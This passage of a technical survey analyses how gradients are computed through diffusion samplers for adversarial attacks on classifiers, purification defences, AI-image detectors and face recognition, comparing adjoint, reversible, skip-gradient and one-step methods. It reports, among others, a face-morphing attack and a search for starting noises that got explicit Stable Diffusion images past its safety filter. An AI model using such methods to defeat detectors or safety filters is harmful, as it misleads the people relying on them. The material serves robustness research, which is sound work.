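The gradient would be inexact even if the states were exact. The exact derivative of the sampler's step is $I-(\rho-\rho')\,\partial E/\partial y$, with $\partial E/\partial y$ evaluated at $(y,\rho)$, where the sampler called the network. An Euler step on the adjoint equation uses the same expression but evaluates $\partial E/\partial y$ at $(y',\rho')$, the other end of the step. For a perfect network trained on a single image, $\partial E/\partial y$ is $1/\rho$ times the identity and does not depend on the state, so any error in the gradient must come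 from using $\rho'$ instead of $\rho$. When $\bar\alpha$ goes from 0.5 to 0.6, $\rho$ goes from 1 to 0.816. The exact factor is 0.816, and the adjoint step gives 0.775, which is 5% too small. Splitting the backward step in two reduces the error to about 2.3%.

Long steps near the clean end add much more error, because $1/\rho$ is large there. If one step takes $\rho$ from 0.3 to 0.1, the exact factor in this model is one third, while the adjoint step gives −1. The resulting gradient is three times too long and points in the opposite direction. A real network's Jacobian is smaller than the model's in directions where natural images vary, so the model is a worst case.

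Taking more backward steps brings the result closer to the gradient of the differential equation's exact solution, but some error remains because the classifier's input is an image from a sampler with 20 or 50 steps. DDIM solves the single-image model exactly, so in that case the gradient of the exact solution matches the gradient of the sampler's output. For a real network, the two gradients converge only as the sampler's own steps become small.

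### DiffPure's stochastic version

Nie and colleagues used an adjoint to attack their own defence. DiffPure denoises by solving a stochastic differential equation from the chosen noise time $t^*$ down to 0:

$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar W, \qquad f(x,t) = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\,\big[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\big].$$

Here $\beta(t)$ is the noise schedule, $\bar W$ is the random path, and $s_\theta$ is the score, which is the network's noise prediction divided by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The attacker starts from the purified image and the derivative $v$ of the loss with respect to it, then solves an augmented system from 0 up to $t^*$:

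$$d\begin{pmatrix}x\\ v\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} f(x,t)\\ -\,v\,\partial f/\partial x\end{pmatrix}dt + \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{\beta(t)}\\ 0\end{pmatrix}d\bar W .$$

The upper row retraces the denoising run and must reuse the same random path, because different noise would lead back to a different starting point. The lower row contains no noise. Nie and colleagues print the lower row without the minus sign, which must be an error because it contradicts their own worked example. The error probably did not affect their experiments, which used the adjoint routine from the torchsde library.

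In the worked example the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$, so the score has a formula and no network is needed. Differentiating the purified value with respect to the noisy one gives

$$\frac{\partial x(0)}{\partial x(t^*)} = \frac{\sigma_0^2\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}{1-\bar\alpha+\sigma_0^2\,\bar\alpha},$$

with $\bar\alpha$ taken at $t^*$. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, $t^*=0.1$, the usual schedule makes $\bar\alpha$ about 0.90. The derivative is then about 0.95 for a variance of 1 and 0.08 for a variance of 0.01, because a purifier that expects tightly clustered data pulls every input towards the mean. Nie and colleagues compared the adjoint's answer with this formula for five variances between 0.01 and 1. As they shortened the solver's step, the relative error fell steadily, and at the same rate for every variance.

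The example confirms that the equation is right and that its discretization error vanishes in the limit, but it leaves out the harder part of the problem, which is recovering the states accurately. For normally distributed data, $f$ is linear in $x$, so $\partial f/\partial x$ is the same at every state, and an attacker who recovered completely wrong states would still get the right gradient. With a neural network, the Jacobian depends on the state, so wrong states can give a wrong gradient.

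In the real attacks, Nie and colleagues solved both equations with a fixed step of 0.001, or about 100 steps from $t^*=0.1$. When they cut the step to 0.0001, robust accuracy barely changed. This is some evidence that step size was not weakening the attack, but it cannot rule out faults that persist at any step size. Robust accuracy did fall when later testers replaced the adjoint.

### Solvers designed for diffusion models

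A general-purpose solver applied to the probability-flow ODE in its original variables makes an avoidable error. The equation there is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = c(t)\,z + k(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,t),$$

and the first term, which only rescales $z$ by a known amount, has an exact solution. Approximating it in small steps wastes accuracy. Exponential integrators solve the linear term in closed form and approximate only the network term.

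*AdjointDPM* (Pan, Liew and colleagues, 2023) does this for both the sampler and its adjoint, using the same change of variables as above, from $z$ and $t$ to $y$ and $\rho$, up to constants. On CIFAR-10, with the same fourth-order solver, the change of variables lowered FID from 9.50 to 4.36 with 10 network calls and from 5.64 to 2.58 with 50. FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. These figures show that the forward run is more accurate, which also makes it easier to retrace, but they do not measure the error of the gradient.

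Pan, Liew and colleagues also used their method to attack a classifier. Using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, they searched within a small box around each starting noise for a perturbation that would make the classifier mislabel the generated image. Across ten classes and hundreds of images, about 51% of the searches succeeded. For the five classes they list, the rate ranges from 45% to 76%. They also applied the method to Stable Diffusion and found starting noises that produced explicit images its safety filter didn't catch. It is impossible to tell how many of the failures were due to gradient error without an exact-gradient run on the same images.

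Blasingame and Liu (2024), in *AdjointDEIS*, built solvers specifically for the adjoint equation. The solvers integrate over the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio and approximate the network term by a Taylor expansion. AdjointDEIS-1 keeps only the first term of the expansion. In the variables used here, it is exactly the Euler step for $w$, so it makes the same 5% error in the single-image example. Exponential integration cannot prevent that error because it comes entirely from the network term. AdjointDEIS-2M also uses the vector-Jacobian product from the previous step to estimate how the network term is changing, without an extra network call.

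A solver's order describes how fast its error falls as the step size shrinks. Halving the step halves the error of a first-order solver and quarters that of a second-order one. Blasingame and Liu prove that AdjointDEIS-1 is first-order and AdjointDEIS-2M is second-order, although the theorem as printed gives the second-order bound for both. These bounds measure error relative to the gradient given by the continuous adjoint equation, which differs somewhat from the gradient of a 20-step sampler.

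Blasingame and Liu also prove that the adjoint of a diffusion model's stochastic differential equation is an ordinary differential equation, because the added noise does not depend on the state. The lower row of Nie and colleagues' system already has this form, but Blasingame and Liu's proof is general. It also means that one family of solvers works for both stochastic and deterministic samplers, with only a factor of 2 changed on the network term.

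The adjoint trajectories of deterministic and stochastic samplers differ by more than a scale factor, although the project page for *AdjointDEIS* describes them as the same up to scale. The factor of 2 multiplies only one of the two terms. In Nie and colleagues' example, denoising from the same noise level gives derivatives of 1 and 0.30 for variances of 1 and 0.01 when the sampler is deterministic, and 0.95 and 0.08 when it is stochastic. The two gradients therefore point in different directions when the data vary widely in one direction and narrowly in another.

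### The face-morphing experiment

Blasingame and Liu tested their solvers on face morphing, an attack that produces one portrait that a face-recognition system accepts as two different people. They started from DiM, a method that blends two faces with a diffusion model, and optimized both the starting noise and the conditioning vector. The loss added the morph's distances from the two faces, measured by the recognition system ArcFace, and a penalty if the two distances differed. Each morph took 50 optimization steps, each with 20 DDIM steps forwards and 20 AdjointDEIS-1 steps backwards.

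The score is the percentage of morphs that match both people when the recognition system's threshold is set to accept 0.1% of impostors. Morph-PIPE is a search baseline that generates a large batch of candidate blends, and Webmorph is an off-the-shelf commercial system.

| Method | Network calls | AdaFace | ArcFace | ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmorph | – | 97.96 | 96.93 | 98.36 |
| DiM | 350 | 92.23 | 90.18 | 93.05 |
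| Morph-PIPE | 2,350 | 95.91 | 92.84 | 95.50 |
| DiM + AdjointDEIS-1, deterministic | 2,250 | 99.80 | 98.77 | 99.39 |
| DiM + AdjointDEIS-1, stochastic | 2,250 | 98.57 | 97.96 | 97.75 |

The deterministic version gained between 3.9 and 5.9 points with about the same number of network calls as Morph-PIPE. The improvement also held for AdaFace and ElasticFace, which the loss did not include. Blasingame and Liu attribute the weaker stochastic result to the difficulty of solving stochastic equations in large steps.

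These gradients were clearly good enough to optimize with, but the experiment gave up the adjoint method's main advantage, which is that it can reconstruct the sampling states instead of storing them. Blasingame and Liu found that the backward pass worked better with recorded states than with reconstructed ones, so they stored all 20. The stochastic version also required the recorded states, because their way of recovering the noise depends on them. An attacker who has stored every state can rerun each DDIM step and differentiate it directly, which gives the exact gradient for the same number of network calls.

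### Samplers that run backwards exactly

Another way to avoid reconstruction error is to change the sampler so that each step has an exact inverse in closed form. EDICT, a 2023 method by Bram Wallace and colleagues, does this by keeping two coupled copies of the latent and updating each from the network's prediction on the other. To reverse the latest update, the attacker repeats the prediction on the copy that the update left unchanged and subtracts the change from the other. The same group's DOODL uses EDICT to compute gradients with respect to the starting noise.

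Blasingame and Liu (2025), in *Rex*, describe a more general scheme, due to McCallum and Foster, that makes any explicit solver reversible. Let $\Phi_h(t,x)$ be the change that the solver makes to $x$ over a step of length $h$ from time $t$. The scheme carries $x$ and a companion $\tilde x$, which start out equal:

$$x_{n+1} = \zeta x_n + (1-\zeta)\,\tilde x_n + \Phi_h(t_n,\tilde x_n), \qquad \tilde x_{n+1} = \tilde x_n - \Phi_{-h}(t_{n+1},x_{n+1}).$$

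To go back, the attacker evaluates $\Phi_{-h}$ at the known $x_{n+1}$ and adds the result to $\tilde x_{n+1}$, which restores $\tilde x_n$. The left-hand equation can then be solved for $x_n$. The constant $\zeta$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the scheme pulls $x$ towards $\tilde x$. Going backwards divides by $\zeta$ at every step, so rounding errors grow. Over 50 steps, they grow by about 5% for $\zeta=0.999$ but nearly 200-fold for $\zeta=0.9$.

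Blasingame and Liu report that earlier reversible samplers for diffusion models, including EDICT, are numerically unstable and work only for deterministic sampling. They say the McCallum–Foster scheme was the only earlier reversible method for ordinary differential equations that stayed stable at small enough step sizes. Their method, Rex, combines this scheme with exponential integrators, extends it to stochastic samplers, and provides reversible versions of DDIM and other common samplers. Its reconstructions are accurate to nearly machine precision.

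An attacker who can recover the states exactly can differentiate each step, as in checkpointing, to get the exact gradient of the reversible sampler. Pan, Liew and colleagues, and later Blasingame and Liu, describe DOODL as limited to gradients for the noise. The published method has this limit, but an attacker who rebuilds a step can also differentiate it with respect to the prompt.

The main drawback of reversible solvers is extra computation. A McCallum–Foster step evaluates the solver twice, so a reversible version of DDIM makes two network calls per step. Computing a full gradient therefore takes about twice as long as it does with checkpointing on ordinary DDIM with the same number of steps, but the attacker stores two latents instead of 50.

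The attacker must also be free to choose the sampler. Someone generating adversarial images has that freedom, and *IDATA* uses it to redesign the sampler. When the sampler is part of a purification defence, replacing it with a reversible one gives the exact gradient for a different defence from the one under attack.

### A recent use against image detectors

*Fragile Reconstruction* uses the adjoint method against detectors of AI-generated images. Only one of its three targets, DIRE, uses a multistep sampler. DIRE runs DDIM in reverse to turn the image into noise, runs it forwards to reconstruct the image, and passes the pixel differences between the two images to a classifier. LaRE² makes single-step noise predictions, and AEROBLADE uses only the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model, so ordinary backpropagation works for both.

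The experiment used four test sets, each with 5,000 real ImageNet photographs and 5,000 images from one generator: ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, VQDM or FLUX. The attack ran 100 iterations of PGD with an adaptive step size and could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for every detector on every test set. Random noise of the same maximum size left DIRE about 85% accurate on the FLUX images, so the damage depended on the direction of the perturbation and not only its size. Perturbations made for one detector and generator also reduced the accuracy of detectors of another type, trained on another generator, to about 50%, mostly because those detectors began putting every image in the same class.

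DIRE is an odd target for a continuous adjoint because its signal consists entirely of discretization error, which the continuous equation leaves out. If DDIM solved its differential equation exactly, running it in reverse and then forwards would return the original image, so the pixel differences and their gradient would be zero. The attack succeeded anyway, so the numerical solver must have supplied a useful direction, through its own errors or in some other way. *Fragile Reconstruction* doesn't compare this direction with a checkpointed gradient, so it doesn't show how close the direction was to the exact one.

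That gap does not weaken the main finding, since an image that fools the detector is a successful attack however the attacker found it. If the attack had failed, though, it would have been unclear whether DIRE was robust or the gradient was bad.

### When an adjoint is worth using

In a 2026 update to the *AdjointDEIS* project page, Blasingame and Liu write that they "now generally discourage use of the continuous adjoint method" for diffusion models. They say that errors in recovering the states and solving the adjoint equation compound, making the gradients noisier than those from checkpointing or a reversible solver. They would still consider an adjoint method when memory is the limiting factor and no reversible version of the sampler is available, provided the equation is well behaved and the solver has a high enough order. In that case, they recommend AdjointDEIS-2M.

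For image models, memory limits rarely force an attacker to use an adjoint method instead of saving the sampler's states. The states take only a few megabytes, and an attacker without room for them probably can't hold the activations of one network call, which the adjoint also needs. Saved states take up too much memory only with very long runs, large batches or much larger outputs such as video, and even then the attacker can move them to main memory.

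Speed is a stronger argument for the adjoint, because the backward solver can take fewer steps than the sampler did. For a 1,000-step purifier, a 100-step backward solve brings the total to 1,200 network evaluations, counting both forward and backward passes, compared with 3,000 for checkpointing. However, the closest available evidence is discouraging, since DiffHammer's mix of fine forward steps and coarser backward ones produced the large gradient error that Kassis and colleagues measured. This shortcut is best checked against a checkpointed gradient on a few images before use.

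## What does the skip gradient leave out, and why does it still work?

Checkpointing and adjoint methods both need a backward pass through the denoising network at every step. ACA, the latent attack by Chen and colleagues, avoids these passes with a shortcut they call the skip gradient. It runs the sampler forwards, takes the gradient at the finished latent and multiplies it by a constant. The constant has no effect on the attack, and the gradient's direction can be badly wrong. ACA still fools the classifier whose gradients it uses on about nine images in ten.

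### Holding the noise fixed

Chen and colleagues start from the noising formula at the last time step and solve it for the clean latent:

$$z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}\,z_T - \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_T}{\bar\alpha_T}}\;\varepsilon .$$

They treat $\varepsilon$ as a constant, so the derivative of $z_0$ with respect to $z_T$ is $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, or about 14.58 for Stable Diffusion.

The weak point is treating $\varepsilon$ as a constant. During training, $z_0$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent draws and $z_T$ follows from them. In the sampler $z_T$ comes first, and both the image and the implied noise depend on it. Differentiating the noising formula with both free to vary gives

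$$I = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_T} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\,\frac{\partial \varepsilon}{\partial z_T}.$$

Chen and colleagues in effect set the second term to zero, which attributes all of the change in $z_T$ to the image. But $z_T$ is almost pure noise, so most of any change to it should count as a change in the noise.

Deleting the network's Jacobian from every DDIM step gives the same constant, because the product of the remaining factors $a_t$ telescopes to $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$. The skip gradient is therefore the exact gradient of a hypothetical sampler that subtracts the same noise predictions whatever latent it starts from. ACA lets each coordinate of the noise latent change by up to 0.1. In the hypothetical sampler, this would change the image latent, whose entries have a standard deviation of about 1, by up to 1.46 per coordinate. The real sampler's output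 changes much less, because its noise predictions change with the latent and cancel most of the difference.

The choice to hold the noise fixed is also arbitrary. An attacker could instead write the same DDIM step in terms of the clean-image estimate $\hat z_0$, the network's other equivalent output, and hold that fixed. The coefficient of $z_t$ is then $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})/(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$, and the product of these coefficients over all steps is almost zero instead of 14.58.

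### Why the constant doesn't matter

ACA never uses the length of the gradient. At each iteration it divides the gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), adds the result to a running total $m_k$ and moves the perturbation $\delta$ by the sign of that total:

$$m_k = \mu\,m_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_{z_T}\ell}{\lVert\nabla_{z_T}\ell\rVert_1}, \qquad \delta_k = \Pi_\kappa\big[\delta_{k-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m_k)\big].$$

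Multiplying the gradient by 14.58 scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so the factor cancels before the sign is taken. Any other positive constant would produce the same images. So in effect, ACA computes the gradient at the finished latent $z_0$ and applies it directly to the noise latent $z_T$, coordinate by coordinate, which is possible only because the two arrays have the same shape.

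The code that Chen and colleagues released works this way and contains no factor of 14.58. It runs all 50 DDIM steps with gradient tracking off, then backpropagates only through the decoder and the classifier. Each of the ten iterations moves every coordinate by 0.04, and the limit is 0.1, so a coordinate that keeps moving the same way reaches the limit on the third iteration. The momentum factor $\mu$ is 1, so the first gradient counts as much as the last. The code also keeps the most recent latent whose image fooled the classifier, so a bad late step cannot undo an earlier success, which is useful when the gradient is unreliable.

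The constant would matter if an attack used the gradient's length to set its step size, or if it added a second gradient that bypasses the sampler, such as one from a penalty on the size of $\delta$, because the constant would then affect their relative weight. ACA penalizes departures from the original image, but the penalty compares finished images, so its gradient also passes through the sampler and carries the same constant as the rest of the loss.

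### A two-dimensional example

A small example that can be worked by hand shows what happens to the gradient's direction. Suppose an "image" has two values, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, variance 1 along $(1,1)$ and variance 0.01 along $(1,-1)$. The two values nearly always rise and fall together, as neighbouring pixels tend to.

For these data a deterministic sampler with many steps has a simple formula. Starting from pure noise, it multiplies each of the two directions by its standard deviation, which is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The Jacobian of the whole sampler is therefore

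$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0.55 & 0.45\\ 0.45 & 0.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the gradient of the loss at the output be $(1,-0.5)$. The exact gradient at the noise latent is

$$(1,\,-0.5)\,J = (0.325,\;0.175),$$

so the attacker should raise both values. The skip gradient is 14.58 times $(1,-0.5)$, so its sign step raises the first value and lowers the second.

To first order, a sign step of size $\eta$ along the exact gradient raises the loss by $(0.325+0.175)\,\eta = 0.5\,\eta$. A step of the same size along the skip gradient raises it by $(0.325-0.175)\,\eta = 0.15\,\eta$, or 30% as much. Estimating this increase from the skip gradient's own magnitude would give $21.9\,\eta$, about 146 times too high, but the normalization makes this error harmless.

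The loss at the output rises fastest when the two values move apart, but the sampler removes 90% of any such change because the data rarely vary that way. The exact gradient includes this effect, so it moves both values together, a change to which the classifier is less sensitive but which the sampler preserves. The skip gradient omits the sampler's effect, so most of its step is a change that the sampler then mostly removes. Taking signs makes the skip step less effective here. Without signs, a step along $(1,-0.5)$ would increase the loss 58% as much as an exact-gradient step of the same length.

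How much weaker the skip step is than the exact step depends on the output gradient. When the output gradient is $(1,0.5)$, the exact and skip gradients have the same signs, so the skip step loses nothing. When it is $(1,-0.01)$, the skip step achieves only about 10% of the exact step's increase.

The same arithmetic applies to a latent with thousands of coordinates. Let $p$ be the share of the exact gradient, measured by absolute size, that falls on coordinates where the skip gradient has the right sign. The skip step then achieves a fraction $2p-1$ of the exact step's increase. In the example, $p = 0.325/0.5 = 0.65$. Random signs give $p$ of about one half and on average gain nothing, while $p = 0.55$ gains 10%. Small gains can still add up over ten iterations, each of which begins with a full, exact forward run that gives the attacker the true image and loss. Progress is slower than with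 exact steps, and the limit on $\delta$ may stop the attack before it succeeds.

### When the step could lower the loss

In the example above, the skip gradient's sign step can never lower the loss, because the only possible sign patterns, apart from reversals, are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are also the data's axes. With other axes, the step can lower the loss. For example, if the data has variance 1 along $(2,-1)$ and 0.01 along $(1,2)$, and the output gradient is $(0.1,1)$, then the exact gradient is $(-0.278,\,0.244)$. The skip gradient's sign step raises both values and lowers the loss by $0.034\,\eta$, while the exact gradient's sign step would raise it by $0.522\,\eta$.

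A small enough step along $(0.1,1)$, without taking the sign, would still have raised the loss. For normally distributed data, the ideal deterministic sampler only stretches or shrinks along fixed perpendicular axes, so it never turns a direction by more than 90 degrees. But a trained network's step Jacobians have different axes at different noise levels, and a product of such matrices can turn a direction by more than 90 degrees. This might happen when a small change in the noise moves an object, because the gradient at the object's new position then gives little information about the noise at that position.

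The more common danger is probably slow progress. The grainy perturbations that PGD produces suggest that an ordinary classifier's gradient lies largely in fine noise, which a diffusion model removes. If nearly all of the output gradient lies in directions the model removes, the skip step barely improves the objective, even if it never makes it worse.

### The same shortcut on purifiers

The skip gradient is related to an older technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2018 for defences with parts that have no usable derivative. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a simpler function in the backward pass. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* explains that, against diffusion purifiers, this function is usually the identity, so the attacker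 uses the gradient with respect to the purified image as the gradient with respect to the input.

For a purifier, the skip gradient is the same as identity BPDA. Adding noise multiplies the image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$, the skip gradient uses $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ as the derivative of the denoising, and the two factors cancel to 1. ACA amounts to BPDA applied to a generator.

The identity can be as poor an approximation to a purifier's derivative as to a generator's, even though a purifier's output resembles its input and a generator turns noise into a photograph. A purifier can return a nearly unchanged picture while removing most of the small changes an attacker makes, and the gradient depends on what happens to those changes. With the first example's axes and output gradient, and DiffPure's CIFAR-10 derivatives of 0.95 and 0.08, BPDA's sign step achieves about a quarter of the exact step's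 increase, slightly less than the skip gradient achieves on the generator.

Xue and colleagues use this approximation to speed up Diff-PGD, their pixel attack through a denoiser. The accelerated version uses a constant in place of the derivative of the denoised image with respect to the input, which is the product of all the step Jacobians. They note that other work, including the text-to-3D method DreamFusion, had approximated this Jacobian similarly. Only the classifier then needs a backward pass, and the constant again has no effect because PGD takes the sign of the gradient.

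As noted earlier, the accelerated attack needs only about 4 GB and, with two denoising steps, half the time. With three steps the time also halves, from 10 seconds per image to 5. The accelerated attack's success rate on ResNet-50 hardly left room for improvement:

| PGD iterations | Largest pixel change | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8/255 | 98.8 |
| 10 | 16/255 | 99.6 |
| 15 | 8/255 | 100 |
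| 15 | 16/255 | 100 |

These numbers show that the accelerated attack works, but the rates are so close to 100% that a moderate loss of strength would not show. The setting is also easy for the approximation, because two or three steps of a 50-step schedule cover only low noise levels, where denoising changes the image little. In the two-dimensional example with $\bar\alpha = 0.96$, roughly the level that three such steps reach on a standard schedule, the exact gradient for $(1,-0.5)$ has the signs $(+,-)$, the same as the shortcut's.

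In a harder test, Xue and colleagues put a five-step purifier in front of ResNet-50 and attacked with ordinary PGD and the original Diff-PGD. PGD's images fooled the defended classifier 35% of the time, compared with 88% for Diff-PGD's perturbed images and 72% for its denoised copies. It is uncertain whether the accelerated version would keep this advantage. It still computes the loss on a purified image, which helps, but it drops the derivative that shows which changes survive purification.

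### How often ACA succeeds

ACA's chain is far longer than Diff-PGD's, so it is a harder test of the shortcut. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and Stable Diffusion 1.4, with prompts written by a captioning model. They tuned an embedding of the empty prompt at each step until the sampler reproduced the photograph, which corrected the errors of running DDIM in reverse. They then attacked one of four substitute classifiers and tested the images on nine others. The table gives ACA's success rates and the transfer rates of Natural Color Fool (NCF), a recolouring attack that was the strongest earlier method in their comparison.

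| Substitute classifier | ACA, white-box (%) | ACA, transfer average (%) | NCF, transfer average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 89.8 | 56.9 | 40.9 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 93.1 | 54.4 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.3 | 59.5 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B | 87.7 | 58.7 | 35.4 |

The ten classifiers mislabelled 6.8% of the clean photographs and 7.4% of the copies regenerated from unperturbed latents, so imperfect reconstruction explains almost none of the attack's success. Images made on ViT-B also got past eleven defences 58% of the time on average. The rate was 63.7% with DiffPure, compared with 15.4% for clean images. The attack relied on transfer, so it needed no gradient through the purifier.

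ACA's white-box success rates are less impressive compared with those of ACE, an older attack that optimizes a colour filter. ACE reached about 99% on the same four classifiers, but its transfer averages were only 11 to 15%. ACA is weaker than ACE on the classifier whose gradients it uses and much stronger on the others. This would make sense if much of ACA's success came from making large changes to the picture, with the gradient supplying only a rough direction.

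Some evidence supports this explanation. In *SCA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared each attack's images with the originals using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. ACA scored 0.597, the highest of the ten attacks they compared, and their own attack scored 0.136. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ACA sometimes changes the main subject, which they attribute to poor captions. When the subject has changed, the classifier's new label may be correct, but the image still counts as a successful attack.

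Perturbing the noise latent by the same amount with random signs and counting the errors would show how much the gradient contributes. Chen and colleagues' main comparison does not include this control, but an ablation of SCA comes closer to it.

### SCA's ablation

SCA also perturbs the starting latent, but its sampler is stochastic and takes only 10 to 20 steps. To reproduce a photograph, SCA makes an independently noised copy of it at each noise level, then computes the noise the sampler would have to add at each step to pass through these copies. It keeps this noise fixed during the attack.

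In place of the skip gradient, Pan and colleagues use a random gradient-free (RGF) estimate. They nudge the latent in random directions $\delta_n$, run the sampler $D$ forwards for each and measure how the output changes. With $v_0$ for the gradient at the output,

$$v_T \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(v_0\cdot\big[D(z_T+\sigma\delta_n)-D(z_T)\big]\big)\,\delta_n .$$

This does include the sampler's effect, but it requires $N$ extra sampling runs. They compared RGF with the skip gradient and with a version they call "no estimation", using ViT-B as the substitute. Their published averages (7.94% for no estimation, 30.68% for the skip gradient and 63.18% for RGF) include ViT-B, so the table lists it separately from the other four classifiers.

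| Gradient | ViT-B, white-box (%) | Average of the other four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 8.9 | 6 |
| No estimation | 12.3 | 7 |
| Skip gradient | 59.6 | 23 |
| RGF | 89.0 | 57 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot ignore the sampler and optimize the classifier's loss directly in the latent space. This appears to contradict ACA, which applies the output gradient to the noise latent as if the sampler were not there.

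The contradiction depends on what "no estimation" means. SCA normalizes its gradient and takes signs just as ACA does, so replacing the sampler's derivative with the identity would give the same attack as multiplying by 14.58. The second and third rows of results would then agree, apart from randomness. But one has 12.3% white-box success and the other 59.6%, so "no estimation" must mean something else. Perhaps the attack computed the classifier's loss on the starting latent without running the sampler, which gives a gradient for a picture of noise, or no gradient reached the latent.

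If the first explanation is right, the row is close to the missing control. It would mean that an uninformative perturbation has almost no effect and that the skip gradient's direction is informative. If the second is right, the row measures only reconstruction error. Both explanations are consistent with ACA's success, because ACA ignores the sampler only in the backward pass and computes its gradient on the image the sampler produced.

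The skip gradient does much worse in SCA than in ACA, which reached 87.7% on ViT-B and 57% on the same four other classifiers. Pan and colleagues suggest two reasons, SCA's small number of steps and its different way of recovering the latent. The two-dimensional example suggests that the stochastic sampler is another. When the sampler starts from Stable Diffusion's noisiest level and the added noise is fixed, the derivatives along the wide and narrow axes are about 0.069 and 0.0007, compared with 1 and 0.1 before. The sampler therefore suppresses the narrow direction a hundred times as strongly as the wide one, rather than ten times. For the same output gradient, the skip gradient's sign step gains 3% of the exact step's increase instead of 30%.

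In that model, the starting latent has little influence on the image because the fixed noise largely determines it. This fits Pan and colleagues' observation that, without a prompt, SCA's output stayed almost identical to the original and the attack failed. The attack worked with a detailed caption, so text guidance may amplify changes that the simple model would suppress.

RGF, like the skip gradient, is an approximation. In a latent with 16,384 entries, an estimate from $N$ random directions has an expected cosine with the true gradient of about $\sqrt{N/16{,}384}$, which is only 0.08 for 100 directions. Pan and colleagues do not give $N$ in their list of settings. Summing gradients over ten iterations would improve the direction somewhat. Because the ablation compares two approximations, it cannot show how far either falls short of the exact gradient.

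SCA and ACA transfer almost equally well across the full set of classifiers. Pan and colleagues report averages of 58 to 63% for SCA and 54 to 59% for ACA, but only the SCA averages include the white-box result. Excluding that result from both leaves a difference of at most 0.6 percentage points for any substitute model. SCA makes much smaller visible changes, which may be due to a better gradient, the fixed noise or the longer captions. Jiang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they built two versions of one attack, APA-SG with the skip gradient and APA-GC with checkpointing.

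## Can the gradient be taken through a single denoising step?

Several methods fall between the skip gradient, which leaves out all of the denoising network's Jacobians, and checkpointing, which keeps them all. These methods run the full sampler to produce the final image but compute the gradient along a shorter path, which can be as short as one call to the network. One call is enough for a working attack, but in a test on face recognition, the success rate was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than with a gradient taken through five steps.

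### The one-step estimate

Every DDIM step already uses its noise prediction to compute $\hat z_0$, an estimate of the finished image. An attacker can stop there, pass the estimate to the decoder and classifier, and differentiate it:

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_0}{\partial z_t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(I-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\partial z_t}\Big).$$

Taking the gradient through a single denoising step keeps one network Jacobian and requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Dropping that Jacobian at $t=T$ would leave only $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, the constant in the skip gradient.

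The estimate is blurred because training minimizes squared error, which leads an ideal network to return the average of all the clean images that could have produced $z_t$. These images are nearly identical when the noise is light, but under heavy noise they differ so widely that their average has no sharp edges. If half the training images were black and half were white, the estimate from pure noise would be mid-grey, a picture the sampler never produces. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) object to guidance based on one-step estimates for this reason, since at high noise levels the guiding model receives blurry images unlike those it was trained on.

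For an attacker, this means that the classifier's gradient comes from the wrong picture. Fine texture is missing from the estimate, and a change that flips the label there may not flip it on the finished image. The network's Jacobian is also biased. For an ideal network it gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_0}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_0\mid z_t),$$

where the covariance measures how the candidate images differ from one another. At high noise they differ most in broad layout, so the gradient favours layout over detail.

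The two-dimensional example used for the skip gradient shows the size of this bias. Starting from pure noise, the deterministic sampler multiplies each direction by its standard deviation, 1 or 0.1, while the one-step estimate multiplies it by its variance, 1 or 0.01, times a small constant. For the output gradient $(1,-0.5)$, the one-step gradient has the same signs as the exact gradient, so its sign step achieves the full increase, while the skip gradient's sign step achieves only 30% of it. For $(1,-0.9)$, the skip gradient has the right signs, and the one-step gradient's sign step achieves about 53% of the exact increase. The results differ because the skip gradient gives too much weight to detail that the sampler removes, while the one-step estimate gives too little to detail that survives.

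Stochastic purifiers suit the one-step estimate better. For normally distributed data, the estimate's derivative equals the one Nie and colleagues derived for DiffPure's whole denoising run, so a single call would give the exact Jacobian. Real images are not normally distributed, so a purifier's Jacobian varies with the random noise. An ideal one-step estimate gives the average of those Jacobians, but it still computes the classifier's gradient on the blurred image.

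### DiffProtect-fast

Liu, Lau and Chellappa (2023), in *DiffProtect*, built an attack that protects people from face recognition by making a system match their portrait to somebody else. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which splits a photograph into a noise latent and a semantic code $c$ describing the face. The attack changes only the code, which the denoising network receives at every step. With $g_t$ for one sampler step and $v_{t-1}$ for the loss gradient at the state it produces, the exact gradient is a sum over the steps:

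$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{t-1}\,\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial c}.$$

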